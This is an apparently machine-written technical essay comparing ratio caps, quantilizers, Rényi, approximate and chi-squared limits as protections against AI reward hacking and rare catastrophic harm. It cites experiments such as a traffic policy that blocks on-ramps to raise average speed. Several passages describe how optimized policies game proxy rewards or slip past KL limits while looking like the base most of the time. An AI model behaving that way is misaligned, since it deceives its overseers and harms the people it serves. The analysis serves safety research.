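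For a given B, no policy has more estimated utility than a quantilizer with the same worst-case expected cost. If a policy's largest probability ratio is r, its expected cost can be as high as r · B, because the hidden cost may fall entirely on the action with that ratio. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1/r of the base has the same worst case and at least as much estimated utility.

### The same divergence at every order

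A top-q quantilizer is the base restricted to an event of probability q. Every action it keeps has the same log-ratio, so its KL divergence, its Rényi divergence of every order and its max-divergence are all ln(1/q), or 2.30 nats for the top-tenth quantilizer. (If the cutoff splits an action, KL and the finite orders above 1 are slightly lower.)

If a policy is the base restricted to some event, its Rényi divergence from the base is the same at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the converse for finite divergences. Any other policy with a max-divergence of k therefore has a KL divergence below k, so only these restricted policies can reach a KL limit of k and a max-divergence limit of k at once.

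The two limits still lead to different policies. Under a KL budget of 2.30 nats, the best policy for the cloud bill is the exponential tilt with a penalty weight of about 7.46. Its estimated saving is 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the quantilizer, but it switches off the backups in 59% of runs, compared with the quantilizer's 10%.

### Enforcing a cap by rejection sampling

A quantilizer needs no training. The designer can draw many actions from the base, rank them and pick one at random from the top fraction. Best-of-n sampling is similar, but it always takes the best of n actions. Developers often already have a trained policy and want to limit it afterwards. Rejection sampling does this for any policy whose probabilities they can compute.

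Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy Q and an optimized policy, here called M. They choose a threshold T, replace each probability M(x) with the smaller of M(x) and T · Q(x), and rescale the results to sum to one. Let ψ be their sum before rescaling. Computing ψ would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impossible for a language model, but the developer can sample from the new policy without it:

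1. Draw an outcome x from M.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, T · Q(x)/M(x)).
3. If the test rejects it, start again.

A single draw from M produces x and passes the test with probability min(M(x), T · Q(x)), so accepted outcomes have the right proportions and a fraction ψ of draws pass. The developer can also draw from Q and accept x with probability min(1, M(x)/(T · Q(x))). Prinster and colleagues note that drawing from Q is efficient when T is small, while drawing from M is efficient when T is large.

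Rescaling weakens the cap, because the final ratio can be as large as T/ψ. Suppose T is 10 and M always switches off the backups, while the base does so with probability 0.01. Clipping lowers M's probability to 0.1. ψ is also 0.1, so rescaling raises the probability back to 1, which is 100 times the base's. The sampler rejects nine proposals in ten on average, but it always ends up accepting the same action. Prinster and colleagues account for this by estimating ψ and testing the rescaled policy against data from the safe one. They also require M and Q to give positive probability to the same outcomes.

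Developers can avoid the problem by drawing once from M and, if the test rejects that draw, using a fresh draw from Q. The probability of x is then min(M(x), T · Q(x)) + (1 − ψ) · Q(x), which is at most (T + 1 − ψ) · Q(x). The ratio to Q(x) is therefore at most T + 1 for any M, and the method needs at most two draws. In the cloud example, the system switches off the backups with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

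*Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes two similar algorithms, by Vyas and colleagues, for reducing the risk of copyright infringement. One combines two models trained on separate parts of the data, but the combination can be difficult to compute for models that generate text token by token. The other uses rejection sampling with an adjustable threshold, and is practical only if the threshold is high enough to avoid rejecting too many samples.

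The cap must apply to the probability ratio of the whole answer, because caps on single tokens multiply over a long text. If a model reasons before answering, a cap on the full transcript also limits the final answer's ratio, because the answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that end in it.

A cap on the probability ratio also helps developers estimate a policy's harm before they deploy it. The expected harm E_P[c] equals E_Q[(P/Q) · c], so they can take recorded cases from the base policy and weight each one by its probability ratio. The cap keeps every weight at or below e^k, which makes it harder for a few unusual cases to dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues use such weights to choose the threshold.

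### Large costs under the base

The guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base's, so it offers little protection if the base's expected harm is already very large. Suppose a laboratory's staff have a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and a top-tenth quantilizer that imitates the staff could raise it to a hundred.

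Defenders can reply that when the costs are unknown, no policy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee. A designer who finds a factor of 10 too high can lower it by keeping a larger share of the base distribution. But defenders must accept that a ratio cap is useful only if the base is safe enough that its harm could grow several times and still be acceptable. Otherwise, the best choice is to imitate the base or not use the system.

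MIRI's post mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, which limits the system's impact only within a restricted domain and might gain more of the benefit of maximizing without causing proportionally more harm. An online essay, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, questions whether the variant helps, because it seems to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilization.

Critics also worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its work. An agent that only wants a good enough result could well do this, since a maximizer is an effective way to get one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating if delegation is very unusual under the base distribution. By the event limit, if the chance of building a maximizer is one in a billion per decision under the base distribution, it is at most one in ten million for a top-1% quantilizer.

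### Errors in the utility estimate

The cost guarantee assumes that an action's true value is its estimate minus a nonnegative cost. Real estimates can also be too low, and then a small average error under the base proves little. If half of the base's actions turn out 1,000 units better than estimated and the other half 1,000 units worse, the average error is zero. But a top-half quantilizer that ranks the overestimated actions higher falls 1,000 units short of its estimates on average, even though its ratio cap is only 2.

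This could happen if ordinary actions have large long-term effects that nobody can foresee. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledges a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Gains and losses still roughly cancel if the ranking is unrelated to the hidden effects, but the ratio cap doesn't guarantee that they cancel.

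Counting only the overestimates repairs the theorem. Let c(a) be how far the estimate for a exceeds its true value, or zero if the estimate is too low. This cost is never negative, so the cost limit applies, and underestimates only make the true value higher than the guarantee. The designer must then know that the base's average overestimate is small, which is a stronger condition than a small average error. In the example above, the average overestimate is 500, and a factor of 2 gives the loss of 1,000.

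The theorem requires only that hidden costs have a finite average under the base distribution, so a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* goes too far in objecting that the guarantee disappears if those costs have no upper bound. But a finite average may still be hard to estimate if it depends on disasters that have never happened, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* itself expresses doubt that useful limits on the cost exist.

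If hidden costs have a known, modest upper bound, a cap can needlessly reduce performance. Suppose no action in the cloud example can have a hidden cost above 15. Always choosing the action with the highest estimate then guarantees a value of at least 35, whereas the top-tenth quantilizer's estimated saving is 26 before subtracting hidden costs.

### Quantilizers and short strategies

Some critics argue that a top-q quantilizer is about as dangerous as a perfect optimizer whose strategies can be at most log2(1/q) bits long, which is 3.3 bits for the top tenth. First, they suppose that the base generates strategies from random bits, so that any given n-bit strategy has a base probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer that samples from about the top 2^−n of the base then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Second, a list of about 2^n strategies sampled from the base probably contains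 one from the top 2^−n, and an optimizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. Researchers had already found that restricting an AI's output was an unsatisfactory way to control it, so the critics conclude that quantilizers fail too.

The first half works only for a base in which short strategies are likely. Suppose an AI gives a one-bit answer, "approve" or "refuse", to requests to release a dangerous chemical, and careful officials approve one in a million such requests. An optimizer restricted to one bit could approve every request, while a top-half quantilizer that imitates the officials approves at most two in a million. Both have one bit of freedom by the critics' measure, but only the quantilizer is limited by what the officials would do.

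The second half shows that the optimizer performs well, and it also makes the optimizer safer. The chance that 2^n fresh samples from the base include any member of a harmful event E is at most 2^n · Q(E). An optimizer that must choose from these samples therefore has the same upper limit on the probability of E as a quantilizer that keeps the top 2^−n fraction of the base.

The objection still applies to very small fractions. At 40 bits the cap is a factor of about a trillion, so the system may always do something the base does once in a trillion attempts. How many bits a task needs depends on the base. If people steering a robot by joystick make coffee in half of their attempts, a top-quarter quantilizer over those attempts succeeds every time, and no harmful act becomes more than four times as likely. If the base is random motor commands, almost all of them make the robot twitch on the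 floor, and any fraction small enough to produce coffee gives a cap too loose to protect anyone.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the same reasoning to language models. If the base imitates a capable person, it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but also unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, and keeping a smaller top fraction of its outputs makes both more likely. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because keeping the top 1/1,024 of the base requires about a thousand samples and gives only 10 bits of optimization. Commenters on the essay reply that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimize without a limit, and that an unsafe base is the bigger danger. One commenter suggests reducing the sampling by training a second model on the selected answers. The cap wouldn't automatically apply to the second model, so the developer would have to test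 its answers against the base again by rejection sampling.

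## The case for Rényi and approximate limits

A single outcome with a large probability ratio violates a ratio cap, even if the system will almost never produce it. Privacy researchers ran into this problem in 2006, because pure differential privacy rules out Gaussian noise. They have since developed limits that allow large ratios as long as they are rare. AI researchers now propose one of these, a limit on the chi-squared divergence, as a defence against flawed rewards.

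### Gaussian noise

Suppose a hospital publishes a count of its patients with a certain disease, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Adding one patient with the disease raises the count by 1, so the output distributions with and without that patient's record, P and Q, are normal curves whose centres are 1 apart. If the published number is x above the centre of Q, the log-ratio of P to Q is (x − 1/2)/σ². This grows without limit as x grows, so the max-divergence is infinite however much noise the hospital adds.

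But large log-ratios are very rare. Under P, the log-ratio follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. With σ = 10, the mean is 0.005 nats, and the log-ratio exceeds 0.5 nats in about one publication in 2.7 million.

The hospital could satisfy a cap with Laplace noise, but Mironov gives good reasons to prefer Gaussian noise. Gaussian tails decay much faster for the same standard deviation, and Gaussian noise often needs a smaller standard deviation when one person affects many published figures. Bun and Steinke consider a publisher who releases the share of people with each of k attributes. For a given accuracy, the dataset must grow in proportion to k under a pure cap, but only in proportion to √k with Gaussian noise.

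AI systems that choose quantities face the same difficulty. Suppose an insulin pump's base policy draws each dose from a normal distribution centred on the dose a clinician would choose, and training moves the centre by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the max-divergence is infinite, so every ratio cap rules out the adjustment unless the designer also cuts off the extreme doses. The max-divergence between language models with softmax probabilities is always finite, but over a long answer, a slight preference for certain tokens can add up to an enormous ratio on a text the model will almost never write.

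### The Rényi event bound

A Rényi budget limits the probability of every event, as a ratio cap does, but the limit depends on the order α. Let E be an event with base rate q, and let s = (α−1)/α. Each term P(x) is the product of P(x)/Q(x)^s and Q(x)^s. Hölder's inequality limits a sum of such products:

P(E) ≤ ( Σ_E P^α · Q^(1−α) )^(1/α) · ( Σ_E Q )^s.

Extending the first sum from E to all outcomes can only increase it, and the full sum equals e^((α−1)·D_α). A Rényi budget of k nats therefore gives

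P(E) ≤ (e^k · q)^((α−1)/α).

The order α sets where the limit falls between KL and the ratio cap. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches e^k · q, the limit a ratio cap puts on the event's probability. At finite orders, the bound falls more slowly than the base rate. If a harm becomes a thousand times rarer under the base, the bound becomes 32 times lower at order 2, 501 times at order 10 and 1,000 times under a ratio cap.

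Mironov gives the example of a budget of 0.1 nats at order 10. An event with a base rate of 0.001 can then become about 2.2 times as likely, and one with a base rate of one in a million about 4.4 times as likely. A ratio cap of 0.1 nats would limit both increases to a factor of 1.1. He calls the Rényi guarantee "conceptually weaker and more onerous in application" because one has to estimate the base rate before judging whether the increase is tolerable.

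If a designer knows a policy's divergence at several orders, each gives a valid bound, and the designer can use the lowest bound. For policy A in the server example, the order-2 divergence gives a bound of 0.037 on the chance of deleting the backups, and the order-4 divergence gives 0.020, which matches the true probability to two significant figures. The order-4 bound is close because the deletions account for almost all of the fourth-power average. Mironov found that, for a mixture of three common privacy methods, using only 13 fixed orders gave nearly the same bounds as using the best possible order.

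The order-2 bound is loose when the budget is tiny. With a budget of zero, the policy is identical to the base, so a one-in-a-million event keeps that probability, but the bound guarantees only that it is at most one in a thousand.

The proof also covers average harm. Replacing the event with a severity h(x) that is never negative gives

E_P[h] ≤ e^(k(α−1)/α) · ( E_Q[h^(α/(α−1))] )^((α−1)/α).

The order of the Rényi limit determines how heavy the harm's tail can be while the guarantee still holds. At order 2, the square of the harm must have a finite average under the base. At order 10, the harm to the power 10/9 must have a finite average, and under a ratio cap, only the harm itself needs a finite average. The corresponding KL bound fails for any heavy-tailed harm.

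### What an approximate cap can hide

Privacy researchers' first response to Gaussian noise was the approximate cap, also from 2006:

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ for every event E.

A policy P satisfies the approximate limit, P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ for every event E, if its log-ratio log(P/Q) exceeds ε with probability at most δ under P. The outcomes in E with log-ratios up to ε have total probability at most e^ε · Q(E) under P, and the rest have total probability at most δ. Bun and Steinke note that the converse holds, up to a small loss in the parameters.

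People often read the definition as a cap of ε that holds "except with probability δ". Mironov shows that this reading is accurate for a single pair of distributions, the usual case for a policy and its base on one prompt, but it doesn't describe what happens in the exceptional cases. With the same ε and δ, a mechanism's protection may decline gradually, to a slightly weaker cap with probability δ/2, a weaker one still with probability δ/4, and so on, or the mechanism may reveal the secret completely with probability δ.

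Two AI policies that meet the same approximate cap can behave very differently. With δ = 0.01, one might exceed the cap slightly in 1% of its runs, and another might act as an unrestrained reward maximizer in those runs. With ε = 0, the approximate cap is a total variation limit, which allows such mixtures, and a larger ε only loosens it. The approximate cap also allows an act that the base never commits, as long as the act's probability is at most δ.

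The Rényi bound reaches zero when the base rate does, so it rules out an act with a base rate of zero. Rényi divergence also heavily penalizes a policy that uses an exploit only rarely. A policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and otherwise writes Kwa and colleagues' high-scoring text has an order-2 divergence of about 1,331 nats from Llama, a hundred times its KL divergence.

Every Rényi budget also implies an approximate cap. Mironov proves that a budget of k at order α gives, for every δ between 0 and 1,

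ε = k + ln(1/δ)/(α−1).

The proof compares e^k · q with δ^(α/(α−1)). If e^k · q is at most δ^(α/(α−1)), the event bound is at most δ. Otherwise it is at most e^ε · q. So P(E) is at most the larger of δ and e^ε · Q(E), which is slightly stronger than bounding P(E) by their sum. With k = 1 and δ = one in a million, ε is 2.5 at order 10 and 14.8 at order 2.

A Rényi budget thus gives a curve of approximate caps, one for each δ. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the privacy guarantees of the 2020 US census and warn that researchers often misinterpret δ. They compare reporting a single point on the curve to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail". But they concede that the parameters of Rényi limits are hard to explain to the policymakers who must choose them.

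### Limiting every order at once

Instead of choosing one order, a designer can limit all of them. Bun and Steinke call a mechanism ρ-zero-concentrated differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every order α above 1,

D_α(P||Q) ≤ ρ · α.

The divergence may grow at most in proportion to the order. Gaussian noise reaches this limit exactly at every order, with ρ = 1/(2σ²) in the hospital example.

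The definition gives a much stronger tail bound than a single order does. Let Z be the log-ratio under P. The limit at order α states that the average of e^((α−1)Z) is at most e^((α−1)ρα). By Markov's inequality, the chance that Z exceeds ρ + λ is then at most e^((α−1)²ρ − (α−1)λ). This holds for every α, and the lowest value is at α − 1 = λ/(2ρ), which gives

P[ Z > ρ + λ ] ≤ e^(−λ²/(4ρ)).

The chance of a large log-ratio therefore falls exponentially with the square of the excess, as in a normal distribution. Setting the right side equal to δ gives an approximate cap with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) for every δ. In the hospital example with σ = 10, ρ is 0.005, so the cap at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.53 nats.

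The event bound improves too, because one can choose the best order for each base rate. With L = ln(1/q), the best order is √(L/ρ), and the bound becomes

P(E) ≤ q · e^(2√(ρL) − ρ), provided that L is at least ρ.

In the hospital example, for an event with a base rate q of one in a million, the bound allows a factor of 1.7, and the largest true factor is 1.6. The factor still has no upper limit as events become rarer, but it grows more slowly than any power of 1/q.

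Bun and Steinke show that a pure cap of ε implies their limit with ρ = ε²/2, which is much smaller than ε when ε is small. This result needs a cap in both directions, so that no outcome becomes much less likely either. Limits on AI systems usually apply in only one direction. A quantilizer, for example, gives zero probability to most of the base's actions. Its divergence is k at every order, so the smallest ρ that satisfies their limit is k.

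Zero-concentrated privacy refined an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum, which limited the mean of the log-ratio and how far it could stray from that mean. Further processing of an output could violate the earlier definition but cannot violate the newer one. Budgets of the same order also add up over successive steps, which is a major reason privacy researchers use them.

These limits exclude some useful methods. Bun and Steinke prove that publishing an accurate histogram under their definition takes a larger dataset as the number of categories grows. An approximate cap avoids this growth. They therefore offer a variant that allows a "catastrophic" failure with probability δ, which brings back the problem of what δ can hide.

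### When a KL budget becomes an approximate cap

A KL budget limits only the mean of the log-ratio. If the log-ratio is almost always close to its mean, the budget limits nearly all of its values. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use this idea to compare a model with a safe one that never saw a given copyrighted work. Suppose the KL divergence is at most k nats, and the log-ratio is within a fraction c of its mean except with probability δ. They prove that

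P(E) ≤ e^((1+c)k) · Q(E) + δ for every event E.

The mean is at most k, so the log-ratio exceeds (1+c)k with probability at most δ. Splitting E as before then gives the approximate cap. The paper compares this result and the ratio cap's event limit to approximate and pure differential privacy, respectively.

The assumption is plausible for long texts whose log-ratio is the sum of many small contributions. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and each independently adds a normally distributed log-ratio with mean 0.01 and variance 0.02. The total has a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of about 4.5, and exceeds 30 nats only about four times in a million. This gives an approximate cap with ε = 30. For a long copyrighted passage with a base rate of e^(−40), this cap keeps the probability below about 0.00005, while the KL event bound for a 10-nat budget gives a limit of 0.27.

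The argument is almost useless unless the log-ratio is concentrated near its mean. In the server example, policy A's log-ratio is about fifty times the mean when it deletes the backups, so an approximate cap with an ε near the mean needs a δ of about 0.02, which is the entire probability of the harm. Testing for concentration is also difficult. To find a log-ratio that occurs once in a million answers, a developer has to sample millions of answers, and an optimized policy may produce extreme log-ratios only on unusual prompts.

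### Order 2 and chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence is the average over P of P/Q − 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, state its relation to the Rényi family:

D_2(P||Q) = ln( 1 + χ²(P||Q) ).

A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other. Chi-squared is especially useful because it gives a simple bound on any average. For any quantity f,

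E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E_Q[ (P/Q − 1) · (f − E_Q[f]) ] ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of f under Q),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The policy can shift the average of f by at most √χ² standard deviations, even if f is heavy-tailed, as long as its variance under the base is finite. If f is 1 for harmful outcomes and 0 for the rest, this gives P(E) ≤ q + √(χ² · q(1−q)). Unlike the general event bound, this one shrinks to q as the divergence shrinks to zero.

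The order also determines the shape of the best policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that under a Rényi budget of order α, unless the budget is large enough to allow only outcomes with the maximum reward, the optimum is proportional to

Q(x) · (reward(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below it.

At order 2, the weight rises linearly above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the weights above the threshold become equal, so the policy approaches a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the policy approaches the exponential tilt. In the cloud-bill example, with a budget of 2.30 nats, the order-2 optimum saves 28.9 and switches off the backups in 23% of runs. Both figures fall between those of the quantilizer and the tilt.

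### A guarantee against reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses chi-squared divergence to analyse reward hacking, which it defines as optimizing a proxy reward and getting less true reward than the base policy does. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic in a simulator. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving, but a policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

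They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. To derive their guarantee, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base, and call them Z̃ (proxy) and Z (true). The difference Z̃ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base, so the chi-squared inequality limits its average under the policy to √((1−r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives

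E_P[Z] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_P[Z̃] − √((1−r²) · χ²) ).

If the policy's gain on the proxy exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must have risen. For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The inequality leads to a training objective that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) improves the bound by finding the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. The worst-case gain in true reward is r·g − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain. The g² is subtracted because raising the proxy uses part of the χ² divergence, and only the rest can lower the true reward independently of the proxy. In the same example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46.

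Both guarantees require the value of r, which depends on the true reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In their experiments, they try several values and keep the one with the best worst-case return.

### States visited and actions taken

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the usual KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, and they measure the divergence on the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there, instead of on its choice of action in each state. Small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. In their simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions but pushes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

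They tested the two changes separately in five environments. The next table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
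| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalizing divergence in visited states rather than in actions alone. In the gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes, switching from KL to chi-squared matters more, but only once the penalty covers states. Applied to actions alone, chi-squared did slightly worse than KL in three environments. For the chatbot, penalizing states and penalizing actions are equivalent because each answer is a single step. There chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, although chi-squared's own results varied less.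 Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of penalty weights.

These comparisons make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because they choose each penalty's weight by true reward, which a developer couldn't measure. The divergence on visited states is also harder to compute than the divergence on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the policy's states and actions from the base's, and use its output to estimate the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's method trained this network too little, so the policy still visited states that the base rarely or never reaches. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. Liu's own method had the best worst-case returns and roughly matched Laidlaw's on true reward.

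### Other evidence for stronger penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 on a small language model, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. Because common reward models seem to have light tails on ordinary prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of the answers. Under KL, the evaluation score rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. Under the Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when training a model to find nonsensical token sequences that fool a reward model. But they gave every order the same penalty weight, and at these orders the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty rather than from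 the order.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also concludes that KL does not make training robust enough, and cites work in which a mixed chi-squared penalty reduced over-optimization. Other researchers doubt that a better divergence is the main remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that any divergence penalty needs either a good base policy or a good proxy to approach the best true performance, and that weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy again. It proposes correcting the reward itself.

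*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that does not need a trusted policy. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, it simulates its training with and without that experience, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the return that the agent currently expects. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method needs a starting set of data that contains no reward hacking, and the simulations add computation to training.

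## How much rare or extreme harm each limit allows

The limits differ most in how much they restrict harm that the base distribution almost never causes. The table compares them at the same budget, k = ln 10 (about 2.30 nats), the divergence of a top-tenth quantilizer. It shows the highest probability that any policy within each limit can give to a harmful event, for base rates of one in a million and one in a trillion.

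| Limit (k = 2.30 nats) | Base rate 10⁻⁶ | Base rate 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Approximate cap, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL | 0.20 | 0.095 |

These are exact maxima, so the KL figures are slightly lower than those from the event bound, 0.22 and 0.11.

Suppose the system runs once a day. The base would cause the one-in-a-million event about once every 2,700 years. The worst policy each limit allows would cause it once every 270 years under the ratio cap, once every 87 years under the order-10 limit, about once a year under the order-2 limit, and once every five days under the KL limit.

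Making the base safer also helps much less under KL, where making the harm a million times rarer only halves the probability the limit allows. To match the cap on the one-in-a-million event, the designer would have to cut the KL budget to about 0.000014 nats, which would leave almost no room for optimization. The limits agree only when the harm is common enough that they all let the policy cause it every time, which here means a base rate of at least one in ten.

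### A policy that reaches the KL limit

The policy behind the KL figure multiplies the probability of every outcome in the harmful event by about 203,000, and the probability of every other outcome by about 0.8.

| | Q | P | Log-ratio | P × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | 0.000001 | 0.203 | 12.22 | 2.48 |
| Everything else | 0.999999 | 0.797 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| KL divergence | | | | 2.30 |

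The harmful event has a log-ratio of about 12 nats, more than five times the budget. It happens in only a fifth of runs, so it adds 2.48 nats to the average, and the other runs subtract 0.18. The policy's order-2 divergence is 10.6 nats and its max-divergence is 12.2, so the same budget applied to either of these stricter measures would rule it out. But in the four runs out of five without harm, the policy's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as the base's harmless behaviour, so a reviewer who saw only those runs could not tell the two apart.

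For the one-in-a-trillion event, the log-ratio roughly doubles to 25.3 nats, so the limit allows the policy to cause the event about half as often.

### From the probability of harm to its size

Suppose an AI system routes a company's shipments, and its mistakes cost at least $1,000 a day. Under the base, the chance that a day's mistakes cost more than t thousand dollars is t^(−1.5), so the average is $3,000 a day. Costs exceed $10 million on one day in a million and $100 billion on one day in a trillion, though the second figure is unrealistic for one company. When the cost exceeds a threshold, it averages three times that threshold.

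The table gives the part of the average daily cost that comes from days when the cost is above a threshold, if a policy makes those days as likely as its limit allows.

| Limit (k = 2.30 nats) | Costs above $10 million | Costs above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $30 | $0.30 |
| Ratio cap | $300 | $3 |
| Rényi, order 10 | $950 | $38 |
| Rényi, order 2 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| KL | $6.1 million | $28 billion |

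Under the ratio cap and the order-10 Rényi limit, larger disasters add less to the average harm because their probability falls faster than their size grows. Under the order-2 Rényi and KL limits, larger disasters add more, and the average harm is unbounded.

The earlier bounds on average harm explain these results. To keep average harm bounded, a ratio cap needs only a finite average harm under the base, and a Rényi limit of order α needs a finite moment of order α/(α−1). KL needs a finite exponential moment, meaning a finite average of e^(h/β) for some β > 0. KL needs this stronger condition because the worst policy within a KL limit of k adds roughly t · k / ln(1/q(t)) to the average, where q(t) is the chance under the base that the harm exceeds t. This amount stays bounded as t grows only if q(t) shrinks at least exponentially.

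The next table applies these conditions to common kinds of tail. In a power law with exponent a, q(t) falls in proportion to t^(−a).

| Tail of the harm under the base | KL guarantee | Rényi guarantee | Ratio-cap guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or thinner | Yes | Every order above 1 | Yes |
| Log-normal | No | Every order above 1 | Yes |
| Power law, exponent 3 | No | Orders above 1.5 | Yes |
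| Power law, exponent 1.5 | No | Orders above 3 | Yes |
| Power law, exponent 1.1 | No | Orders above 11 | Yes |
| Power law, exponent 1 or less | No | None | No |

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a Rényi guarantee for heavy tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. Under a Rényi budget of any order above 1, the policy's average gain in reward grows at most like (budget + constant)^(1/θ). Any such order works because these tails have finite moments of every order. The theorem does not cover power laws, for which the designer has to choose an order high enough for the tail's exponent.

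They also give an example in which KL fails. A selector draws n values from such a distribution, picks the largest with probability c/ln n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the information the choice carries about the values, measured by KL, stays bounded, but the average chosen value grows without limit, at least in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

Real harms have a maximum, so their average can't be infinite. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can take in only finitely many texts. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A maximum makes the KL guarantee finite but can leave it nearly useless. Suppose an event that would kill eight billion people has a base rate of one in a trillion. The expected number of deaths is 0.008 under the base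 and at most 0.08 under the ratio cap, but up to 760 million under the KL limit.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

The mathematics of extreme harm also applies to extreme reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U, which the system optimizes, as the sum of the true value V and an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, e^(sx) times the chance of exceeding x grows without limit as x increases. Their first theorem is that if a distribution Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

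The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of exceeding it from q(t) to c/t, keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Each unit of probability moved above t raises the mean by about t or more, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q(t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

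If a proxy reward had the same distribution as the shipping costs, in thousands, its average under the base would be 3. Increasing the chance of a reward above 100 million from 10⁻¹² to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ would raise the average to about 1,003, with a KL divergence from the base of only 0.00005 nats.

A further theorem extends the result to language models. It assumes that the system's actions have predictable effects and that the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation fits both assumptions, because each token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. The policy in the proof multiplies the probability of every answer with reward above the threshold by the same factor. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over answers equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of reward.

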